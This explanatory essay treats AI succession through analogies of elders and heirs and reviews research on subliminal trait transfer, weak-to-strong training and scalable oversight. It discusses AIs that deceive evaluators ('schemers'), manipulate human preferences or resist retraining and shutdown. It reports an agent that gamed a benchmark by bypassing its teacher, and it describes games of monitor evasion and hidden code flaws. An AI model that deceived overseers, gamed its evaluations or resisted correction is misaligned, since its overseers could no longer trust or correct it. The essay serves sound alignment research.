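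### Custom, law and office

Landless parents in Sweden had only custom to rely on. Children were in principle bound to look after old parents if they could, but poor relief had to support many old people. Many of the children were no doubt too poor to help, so not all of them were shirking a duty. Custom also seems to weaken as societies change. Rudnev and Vauclair cite a study of Chinese cities which found that people in more modern cities expressed less devotion to their parents and gave them less material support.

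Several governments have turned the custom into law. Since 1996, parents in Singapore who are 60 or older and can't support themselves have been able to claim maintenance from their children before a tribunal. A 2007 Indian law allows older people who give away property on condition of receiving care to have the gift cancelled if they aren't cared for. Eighteenth-century Sweden had much the same rule. In July 2013, when a revised Chinese law on the rights of the elderly took effect, a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months.

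These laws apply however capable the child is. A Nobel prizewinner in Singapore owes his mother maintenance on the same terms as a taxi driver. But the laws give parents a claim to money, or at most to company, and hardly any say over what their children do. The mother can't use the tribunal to make her son change jobs or go to church. If similar laws protected people against far more capable AI systems, those people might be comfortable but still have no influence on how anything is run.

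An office can carry much more authority than a claim to maintenance, and it also need not depend on ability. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday. A council of nobles governed in his name for years, and none of them took the crown. Each had reason to fear what the others would do without a king they all accepted. Edward V was 12 when he became king in 1483, and presumably much more capable than a baby, but within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, took the throne. The office protected a child king only as long as enough powerful people gained from defending it.

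The AI equivalent would be several systems that each prefer having people in charge to having a rival in charge. That might hold for some time, but it would depend on the balance between the systems, and people would contribute little beyond their title. Henry likewise had very little authority as a young king, because his council made the decisions and issued them in his name.

People keep up the custom of respecting elders partly because they expect to be old one day. In a story collected by the Brothers Grimm, a couple make the husband's old father eat in the corner from a wooden bowl. Their small son starts to build a trough and says his parents will eat from it when he is grown up, so they bring the grandfather back to the table. An AI model is also replaced by a successor, often within months, so a custom of respecting predecessors might benefit it too. This would give the model a reason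 to respect people only if it cares what happens to it after it is replaced, and if its successors don't distinguish between old models and old humans.

### A baby's hold over its mother

Hinton doesn't expect people to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain control, because both help it achieve its other goals. As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he said the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. People are the baby in this comparison, even though they are the elders, so he wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

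A baby can control its mother without any competence. It cries without knowing what is wrong. The mother finds the crying hard to bear and wants the baby to be well, so she uses her own intelligence to work out whether it is hungry, tired or ill. The baby never has to check her work, so it loses nothing by being far less capable than she is, and it is better off if she is clever.

Hinton also answers the worry that a very capable AI would remove the instinct. He expects most such systems wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die. A mother who could take a pill to stop caring about her baby would normally refuse it, because she cares now and can see what would happen if she took it. If this is right, greater ability would make a system's concern for people more secure, provided the concern was genuine to begin with.

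One difficulty with the comparison is that the baby controls very little. It can make its mother get up at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it is vaccinated, even when it objects. Hinton said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", and parents are in charge of their children. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A maternal AI might keep people safe and well while overruling them on most things that adults now decide for themselves.

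Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to produce such an instinct, as Hinton admits, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* (Shibu, 2025). Evolution prepared human mothers for their task. Mammals have nursed their young for well over 100 million years, and mothers who ignored a hungry infant left fewer descendants. The baby's cry and the mother's response evolved together, so the cry is a fairly good sign of need, and the response usually meets it.

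Developers have no such history to build on, and the training signal they do have is a risky substitute. A model rewarded whenever people seem content may learn to care about their welfare, or it may learn to stop their complaints, as a bad nurse might sedate a crying baby. The two can look the same from the outside for a long time. But evolution had no foresight and could select only for surviving offspring, while developers can choose what to aim for and test many versions of a model before releasing one.

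Even with all that preparation, maternal care is conditional. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy documented that mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns when food was short or nobody could help them. Our species survived because enough mothers kept caring for their newborns. If people depended on one dominant AI system or on many copies of it, they could not count in the same way on some systems caring for them when others did not.

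### A child who hires an adult

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a less comforting comparison, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. He has to hire an adult to run the company, manage his money and make the decisions a parent would make. He can't see references or résumés, so he must choose based on an interview or work trial he designs himself.

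Cotra divides the applicants into saints, sycophants and schemers. Saints want to look after the boy's long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever pleases him now or fits the letter of his instructions. Schemers want the company for themselves, and a clever one will say in the interview whatever a saint would say. Cotra argues that training an AI model is similar, because it favors whichever model does well on the tests, whatever its reasons.

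The boy has no authority based on knowledge. He does own the company, which gives him a great deal of authority while he can still dismiss the manager. But he would first have to find out that something was wrong, and the manager writes the accounts. Yde could tell for herself when she was hungry, whereas the boy could live comfortably for years while somebody took the company's assets. By the time he was old enough to notice, there might be nothing left to reclaim.

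In real life the boy would also have rights that other adults protect. A court would appoint a guardian, auditors would examine the accounts, and the manager would have to fear prison. Cotra deliberately leaves these people out because there might be nobody more capable than the AI to protect humanity in the same way. That is a strong assumption for the near future, when regulators, rival companies and older AI models could all help check the AI. It becomes more reasonable as the gap between people and AI grows.

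In ten years the boy may understand the accounts, but people have no similar prospect of catching up with AI. They do have one advantage over him, because developers can retrain an AI instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

The boy also remains the best source on his own wishes. He may want to live near his friends, or to keep on the people who worked for his parents, and the manager couldn't learn this from any amount of business experience. A saint would ask him and take the answer seriously, whereas a sycophant would ask and then make sure he soon wanted whatever was easiest to provide.

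### Who decides what elders want?

Gholinejad argues most directly for human authority, saying that its boundary should not move as AI becomes more capable. In his view, even an agent that predicts the results of a choice better than the engineers do has no right to make that choice for them, because the project's owners have to answer for its costs, its risks and their obligations to other people. He labels this an opinion. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AIs that prove wiser than people should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

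Gholinejad is surely right that being able to do something well doesn't entitle anyone to do it. A brilliant accountant has no right to spend her client's money. The harder problem is how a client can exercise authority over work he can't follow. Gholinejad illustrates part of it with a simple model of software changes that rest on outdated information. If people can review *c* changes a week and agents make *r*, with *r* larger than *c*, the number of such changes that slip past review each week is

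*q*(*r* − *cd*)

Here *q* is the share of changes that rest on outdated information, and *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches one when she reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 23%, *d* is 80%, and people can review 100 changes a week. If agents make 100 changes that week, about five problems go unnoticed. If they make 1,000, about 212 do, so ten times the output produces roughly 46 times as many unnoticed problems, though not every one will do harm. The model keeps *d* fixed, but a reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the problems if the agent were far more capable than she is, even in the changes she reads.

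He proposes that people stop trying to read every change and concentrate on the decisions behind the changes, which are shorter and far fewer. People record what they want, and automatic checks hold the agents to it. This would preserve much of people's authority if the record were complete and up to date. In practice, such records go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public software projects, about half of which had a file of instructions for AI agents. In a typical file that mentioned locations within the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations could no longer be found.

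People's wishes also go out of date, so someone has to keep asking them. Arnt could leave Yde hungry, but he couldn't persuade her that she had eaten. A far more capable AI, by contrast, might not need to defy its elders if it could get them to agree by influencing what they say they want. In the speech that Shibu describes, Hinton suggested that AI could one day steer people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to do something by promising candy.

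Such influence doesn't require bad intentions. The immigrants' daughter got her father to agree to treatment by keeping the risks from him, because she wanted him to live. An AI system could sway a decision just as much by choosing which options to mention first, or by explaining the option it favors slightly better than the others. If its training rewards people's approval, it may do this without anyone planning it.

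A capable heir might also stop asking its elders what they want. If it can predict their answers more accurately than they can, it learns nothing new by asking. Whether the elders then lose their authority depends on why their wishes mattered. If the heir wanted only information, it no longer needs them. But some choices count because the person concerned makes them. A perfectly accurate opinion poll doesn't elect a president, and a doctor who is certain that a patient would consent still needs the consent. An heir that accepts this principle will keep asking however capable it becomes. Becoming more capable won't make it accept the principle, though, so its elders have to include it among the values they pass on.

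It is hard to say exactly when influence becomes illegitimate, since a good adviser also changes her client's mind. One reasonable test is whether the client would object if he knew how she had done it. But an heir that is better at everything could probably also influence whether its elders object. Elders can make this harder by writing down what they want before they hear the heir's advice, and by consulting a second system that gains nothing from agreeing with the heir. They can also insist that important decisions stay reversible, so that they can change their minds after the conversation with the heir ends.

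## Does sharing a kind of mind matter more than the size of the gap?

A learner's inductive bias is what it tends to believe or prefer before it sees its teacher's examples. Any set of examples fits many rules, and this bias determines which one the learner adopts.

Suppose a father praises his son for admitting that he broke a vase, ate the last of the cake and skipped his homework. The boy concludes that he should tell the truth. Another learner gets the same praise for the same admissions, but concludes that it should tell the father whatever he already believes. Both rules fit every lesson, because the father can recognise an honest admission only when he knows what happened.

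More lessons of this kind don't help. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

odds after the lessons = odds before × (chance of the lessons if "tell the truth" is right ÷ chance if "agree with him" is right)

These lessons are equally likely under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds never change. If the boy starts out 9 to 1 in favor of the truth-telling rule and the other learner 9 to 1 against it, they will be just as far apart after 10,000 lessons. A lesson can distinguish the rules only if the father is wrong about something, hears the learner correct him, and later finds out that the learner was right. If he is ten times as likely to praise the learner on such an occasion under the truth-telling rule, one occasion brings the second learner to about even odds and two bring it to 11 to 1 in favor.

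A larger capability gap makes it more important that elder and heir have the same kind of mind. A father finds out fairly often that he was wrong about his young son, but an elder who can't follow the heir's work rarely discovers such mistakes, so more depends on the heir's bias.

### Do parents succeed because they understand children?

Some AI safety writers argue that parents succeed because they understand how children learn. A mother can give her toddler chocolate for using the potty without worrying that he will grow up to live for chocolate, because she knows roughly which lessons last and which he will outgrow. Older children also help by avoiding experiences that would turn them into people they don't want to be. Developers know much less about how AI models learn and which lessons will last.

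Others reply that parents deserve little of the credit. Most couldn't explain how children learn, and many pass on values they never tried to teach. Their children come to resemble them through genes, shared surroundings and copying adults who aren't paying attention. Deliberate teaching still has some effect, since parents who set out to raise pianists would surely raise more of them than other parents do.

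Parents may still understand much that they can't explain. If a girl shares her sweets only while her grandmother is watching, her mother can guess what will happen when the grandmother leaves, partly because she remembers being a child herself. Such understanding depends on having a similar mind. If parents pass on their values without understanding their children, the similarity probably matters even more, because their success then depends on it alone.

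Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that children respond to upbringing as they do because of how human brains work. An AI works differently, so the same upbringing needn't have the same result. By contrast, Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training matters more than the underlying machinery for a sufficiently capable AI. Developers also have an advantage over parents because they can change how a model learns as well as what they teach it.

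Experiments in which one AI model teaches another offer a way to test how much the learner's starting point matters.

### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

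1. They told a model that it loved a particular animal, such as pandas. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A program discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
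5. They asked the student for its favorite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student. The control had learned from number lists by a model with no such instruction.

The student often named the teacher's animal. The effect was even stronger for politicians. In one case the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet the lists of numbers looked ordinary, and a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's numbers from the control's did little better than chance.

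Behavior can pass between models in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a model to always try to cheat at a computer chess game, then had it write lists of numbers. They trained student models to match its probabilities for each next number. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved at the task from 27% to 60%.

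A teacher model can pass on a preference without writing the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge model that favored a particular animal only chose between them. Training on those choices shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect. This matters for AI succession because companies already use older models to grade newer ones.

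In all of these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues used different base models, such as GPT-4.1 for the teacher and Qwen for the student, the preference did not transfer.

### Why a common starting point matters

A toy model with two adjustable settings, *a* and *b*, shows how the effect can arise. Both start at zero. The model's fondness for owls equals *a*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. Raising the teacher's *a* to 2 gives it a fondness for owls and also raises its *a* + *b* to 2.

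The student learns to copy the teacher's numbers, so its *a* + *b* must also reach 2. Standard training changes each setting in proportion to its effect on the error. The two settings affect the error equally, so both rise to 1. The student ends up half as fond of owls as the teacher, though its training never mentioned them. If a student's fondness for owls depended on a third setting instead, it could copy the numbers perfectly without becoming fond of owls.

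Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse it further. In simplified form, let Δ be the list of changes that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be a table of how much each setting affects each output. If the student starts as a copy of the original and Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ. The student's first step of training is then proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

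Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever data it trains on. Individual traits may still move away from the teacher's. The guarantee doesn't hold if the student and teacher start from different settings.

The original proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts. They used small networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student began from the same starting point as the teacher and learned only to copy its three extra outputs on images of random noise.

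On average, the student could then read 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. In training, 78% of its steps pointed towards the teacher's skill, though only very slightly, and the small gains added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that affected this skill, accuracy fell to 10%. Li and colleagues found in similar experiments that the effect required the teacher and student to share a starting point.

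The link between owls and particular numbers seems to be an accident of how each model turned out. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's settings, then used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another, whereas noise should have blurred any faint meaning in the numbers. Subliminal learning therefore seems to need more than the same kind of mind, since two models could have the same design and training text yet lack the quirks that carry the signal.

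### How strict is the limit?

Later work found weak transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using a family of small open models. They looked for students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of any control student:

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
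|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting settings, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not starting settings | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also used a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and a shared base gave no consistent advantage in their smaller models. But those probabilities include the probability of "bear", so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. In a variant of the method, removing animal names from what the student copied sharply reduced the effect, and nearly eliminated it between two models of different sizes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects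 Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Different models can apparently learn traits from the meaning of each other's output, but they pick up much less from its quirks.

Even with a shared base, the effect is inconsistent. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral showed almost none of it, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from models that favoured them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get it with full retraining, though in a much smaller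 model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

### Old bases and new ones

A successor built on the same base may inherit more from its predecessor than anyone intended. Filtering bad examples out of the predecessor's data won't reliably prevent this, because the numbers from the chess cheat contained no chess to filter out. The inheritance is also somewhat inexact. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, which could be one source of value drift.

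This inheritance is roughly like the temperament children get from their parents' genes, because it happens without teaching and whether or not the trait is good. A company that trusts its current model might welcome it, but one that has found a serious fault in that model would do better to have an unrelated model write the data and grade the answers.

If the new model has a new base, most of the hidden inheritance should stop, which removes some bad habits along with good ones that nobody had thought to write down. The company then has to pass on its standards through examples, instructions and grades, so the new model's bias matters more. A new base may also bring a large jump in ability, which would make the predecessor's lessons less reliable and the heir's interpretation of them harder to predict.

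In one of Tang and colleagues' comparisons, the heir's size mattered less than its origins. Using the richer method, their 160-million-parameter model passed its fondness for bears to every larger model in the family up to 2.8 billion parameters, about 17 times its size. It acquired little from any of them. But size is only a rough guide to ability, and even a very capable model has no particular reason to reject a fondness for bears, whereas it might have reasons to reject a rule that limits what it can do.

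### How human-like are language models?

Models learn human concepts from human writing, which is one reason to expect them to have human-like values. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they had no concept of evolutionary success to adopt as a goal, so they acquired drives such as hunger and lust instead. A base model already has the concept of honesty when developers begin to reward honest behavior, so it may be easier to make honesty itself the model's goal.

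Models also seem to use human ideas about character. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that training pushed them towards the sort of character who would write such code. On this explanation, the models relied on human stories about villains, although programmers who write sloppy code don't normally become villains.

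Subliminal learning is a good reason to doubt that the resemblance goes very deep. No person comes to love owls by studying lists of random numbers. Nief and colleagues also found that a student's new preference could depend on its instructions, whereas a child who loves wolves still loves them when nobody is using her name. When the instructions told the student that it was Qwen, as they had during training, it named wolves in about 50% of its answers. Without instructions, it did so in about 13%, not far above its original 9%.

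Models therefore seem to share our concepts more than our way of learning. If so, people's intuitions about models should be more reliable in situations that human writing covers well than in those it doesn't, such as being one of a thousand copies working on the same project.

How much this matters depends on what people ask of AI. An image classifier may handle ordinary photos well even if someone can alter a photo of a gorilla so that the classifier labels it a school bus. Likewise, a model with strange quirks might be a good assistant, as long as the quirks don't lead to disaster. An AI that ruled the world would have to meet a much higher standard, but few people would trust a human in that position either.

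A human-like model could also be harder to keep corrigible. People resist imprisonment, brainwashing and death, and a model that has learned about these from human writing may react to retraining or shutdown in the same way. Developers may therefore prefer a model that is less like us in this respect.

### Are AI generations closer to each other than to us?

An AI elder and heir built on the same base start as identical sets of numbers, which makes them more alike than any parent and child. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer some evidence that this likeness persists after further training. They looked for the internal change that accompanies a model's trait, such as happiness or a love of cats. They then made this change directly and tested whether it helped the model predict what another model with the same trait had written.

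It helped between two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, that had gone through different later training, but it made OLMo's predictions worse for number lists written by Qwen. Related models therefore seem to represent traits more similarly than unrelated ones do, though the test was narrow.

An AI elder might thus be able to predict how its heir will extend a lesson, much as a parent can, so people would have good reason to use its help. But an elder and heir with similar minds may also share faults. A model that has learned to tell people what they already believe may fail to flag the same habit in its heir. Magistrali and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges tend to favor answers that resemble their own. An unrelated judge is less likely to share the fault, so it makes sense to use both kinds of judge.

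### Can greater ability change the kind of mind?

Tang and colleagues compared copies of the same model saved at different points in pretraining. With the richer method, copies from very early on (2,000 of 143,000 steps) could pass a preference to later copies but acquired almost nothing from them. Training changed what the model could learn from others, even though its design stayed the same. The less developed teacher could still influence the more developed student, which is encouraging for succession.

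How much a model changes when it becomes more capable probably depends on the source of the gain. Giving a model more time to think doesn't change its weights. More reinforcement learning does, but it builds on the same base model. A new architecture could completely change how the model learns, and then even extensive experience with its predecessors would not be a safe guide.

Greater ability can also expose existing differences in values. Suppose an elder and its heir both want to relieve patients' pain, and always choose the same drug from those a hospital has in stock. The heir later becomes able to design new drugs, and finds one that ends pain but leaves patients indifferent to their families. The heir may consider this a success, while the elder would have been horrified. Nobody could have discovered the disagreement from their earlier choices, because none of the hospital's drugs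 had this effect.

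## Can a weaker teacher pass its standards on to a stronger learner?

A learner given flawed lessons can copy them, mistakes included, or work out what the teacher meant and do it better. Suppose a bookkeeper who often makes mistakes in her sums trains an apprentice with a gift for arithmetic. He will repeat her mistakes if he learns to write down whatever total she would have written, but if he learns to add, he will soon surpass her, even though every page she showed him contained errors.

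In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested which of these happens when a small language model trains a much larger one. The small model stood in for people training AI systems whose work they can't properly judge, a problem nobody could yet study directly.

### How the experiment works

The researchers followed the same steps for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, for example on whether a review is positive or negative. This model was the teacher, and it still made many mistakes.
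2. The teacher labelled a fresh set of examples.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, because it shows roughly how well the larger model can do the task.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

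If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. A student that copies its teacher's answer to every question recovers 0%.

The students almost always outscored their teachers, but the share they recovered depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share recovered | With a larger student |
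|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, including ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Sometimes over 40% with narrow gaps, but close to zero with the smallest teachers | Fell |
| Predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | Stayed low |

A wider gap therefore doesn't always make teaching harder. Larger students probably did better on the language tests because they already knew most of what they needed. A model that has read millions of reviews can tell praise from complaint, so it can work out even from careless labels which question its trainers want answered. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses simple mathematical models to show that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and supply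 the hard parts from its own earlier training. In chess, a weak teacher's bad move is a poor clue to the best one, which may partly explain why larger students recovered less.

The preference task matters most for succession, because companies use predicted preferences as scores in reinforcement learning. The students gained least on this task. They ended up with roughly their teachers' standards and improved on them only a little, so the low share doesn't mean that they lost those standards.

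### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, especially when the gap in ability was wide. A student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the training examples. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which an elder in a real handoff wouldn't have.

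Later work suggests that too much teaching can undo the student's advantage. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a larger student outperforms its teacher only when it sees a limited amount of the teacher's output, and with enough output it ends up no better than the teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) explain how this can happen even if the student is no more capable than the teacher. With too few labels, the student can't tell what the task is, and with too many, it has enough information to reproduce the teacher's errors. In between, it may learn the broad pattern without the errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, describe a similar sequence in which a student with plenty of data first corrects its teacher's labels and may then get worse if training continues.

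The result also depends on how the student already reasons. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares models that learned from scarce examples or unreliable scores. Some found a general solution, while others only memorised their training examples. The best predictor of which models would generalise was whether the steps in a model's reasoning supported its answers before this training began. One small Llama model failed at first, but succeeded after the researchers prepared it with worked examples of reasoning and more text on the subject.

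In the original experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. This encouraging result may not hold when the teachers are people. The students had little practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes, but a model trained on human writing has had a great deal of practice at predicting what people say, including when they are mistaken. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that a very capable model might easily learn to give its trainers the answers they would have given themselves.

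The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less when the teacher and student were closer in size, and sometimes made the results worse.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct copying can also damage a capable student by pulling it down towards the teacher's level and eroding its general abilities. It proposes identifying what distinguishes a better model from a worse one and making the same change to the student. If this worked for standards of conduct, a teacher could pass on an improvement in its behavior without passing on its limitations.

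### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. On average the teachers scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the students closed about 46% of the gap between the teachers and the ceiling models. The students gained most on tasks where they and their teachers tended to make different mistakes. This link between gains and differing mistakes was much weaker, but still present, after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

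The weak teachers also correctly answered some questions that the ceiling models, trained on correct labels, got wrong. Students trained on the teachers' labels answered 42% of these questions correctly, so this training had passed on knowledge that the ceiling models lacked.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: the less a student resembles its teacher, the more it can gain. This complicates the case for an heir who thinks like its elder, because such an heir is less likely to notice the elder's mistakes. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI heirs will be less likely to correct their elders' mistakes, even if they are better at everything.

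When the lesson is about what people prefer, a student seems to learn more from a teacher close to it in ability. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a teacher with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved a student of the same size more than a teacher with 1.5 billion did. These results can both be right, since two equally capable models can still make different mistakes.

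### From labels to values

In April 2026, Anthropic set Claude agents to work on an open safety problem, how to improve weak-to-strong training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine agents recovered 97% after five more days. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it found no significant improvement.

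Some of the gains came from relying less on the teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a method in which a program estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the student trains on something closer to its own first opinion. This method recovered 78% of the gap. One agent cheated by ignoring the teacher altogether. It noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified the result, but it shows that a student can score highly without learning anything from the teacher.

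Trusting the student over the teacher makes sense when the student is more likely to be right, as with a gifted apprentice doing arithmetic. It is riskier with values. Suppose a grandmother labels stories as kind or unkind, and mislabels a few because she is tired. A student that overrules those mistakes reflects her values better than her labels do. But if the student thinks white lies are kind and she doesn't, it will overrule her on that too. Training that rewards confidence strengthens both kinds of disagreement. The share recovered can't distinguish them unless somebody already has the correct labels, and people may not agree on the correct labels for contested values.

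A student that can pick out the honest answer in every pair might still lie when it has something to gain. The share recovered on a preference test is therefore mainly evidence of whether the student understands its teacher's standards, and only indirect evidence of whether it will follow them.

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing conduct. Its teacher had 14 million parameters and its student 410 million, both tiny by present standards. In one experiment, the models used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They counted as fair if they made that prediction equally often for men and women. A teacher trained to be fair produced a fairer student, but the student became fairer than its teacher only when its own training also penalised unfairness.

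Privacy carried over much less well. The researchers trained models on emails from the energy company Enron, then tested how often the models could complete passages from memory. Privacy training reduced the teacher's rate from 18% to 14%, but its student's rate fell only from 45% to 44%. Training the student directly for privacy lowered its rate to 26%, still well above the teacher's.

This is partly because the student learned from different emails, which the teacher's privacy training didn't cover. But larger models also memorise more. The small teacher didn't reveal private information partly because it couldn't remember it, so its output didn't show a more capable student how to withhold what it remembered. Similarly, a forgetful father may be safe to confide in, but his daughter can't learn discretion from his example. The same problem could affect any standard that an elder kept only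 because they couldn't break it.

### Checking a more capable heir

An elder can also influence an heir by checking its work, which gets harder as the heir improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, so a checker is more likely to accept their wrong solutions. But the checker doesn't always need to be more capable. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model's disagreement with the first helped flag errors. On the MMLU exam, a model of the same size from a different family was as useful a checker as a much stronger one, though stronger checkers were better on trivia questions.

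Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a gap in ability affects oversight by having language models play games against each other. One side was the overseer, and the other tried to defeat the oversight. Each model received two Elo ratings for each game, one for its skill as overseer and one for its skill when overseen. If these ratings are *G* for the overseer and *H* for its opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

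1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer an even chance. If its opponent leads by 400 points, the overseer wins about once in 11 games.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some minimum ability *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all and its skill stays at a floor, *s*. Above *g*₁, skill rises in a straight line:

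skill = *s* + α(*g* − *g*₁)

Here *g* is general ability, and the slope α is how many points of skill each extra point of ability adds. At a higher level, *g*₂, skill reaches a ceiling, and more ability no longer raises it. Chess has a floor, since toddlers lose every game even if one is slightly cleverer than another. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, because two perfect players always draw, even if one is cleverer. In a simple counting game the researchers used as a trial, the models' results roughly followed all three parts of the curve.

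### Four games of oversight

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker or stronger model judges which is right. In the code game, a model adds a hidden flaw to a program, and a reviewer decides whether the program is safe. In the wargame, one model plays an AI system trying to escape its developer, another plays the monitor trying to contain it, and a third narrates and decides who won.

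| Game | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Skill of the overseen as ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargame | Rises | Roughly flat |

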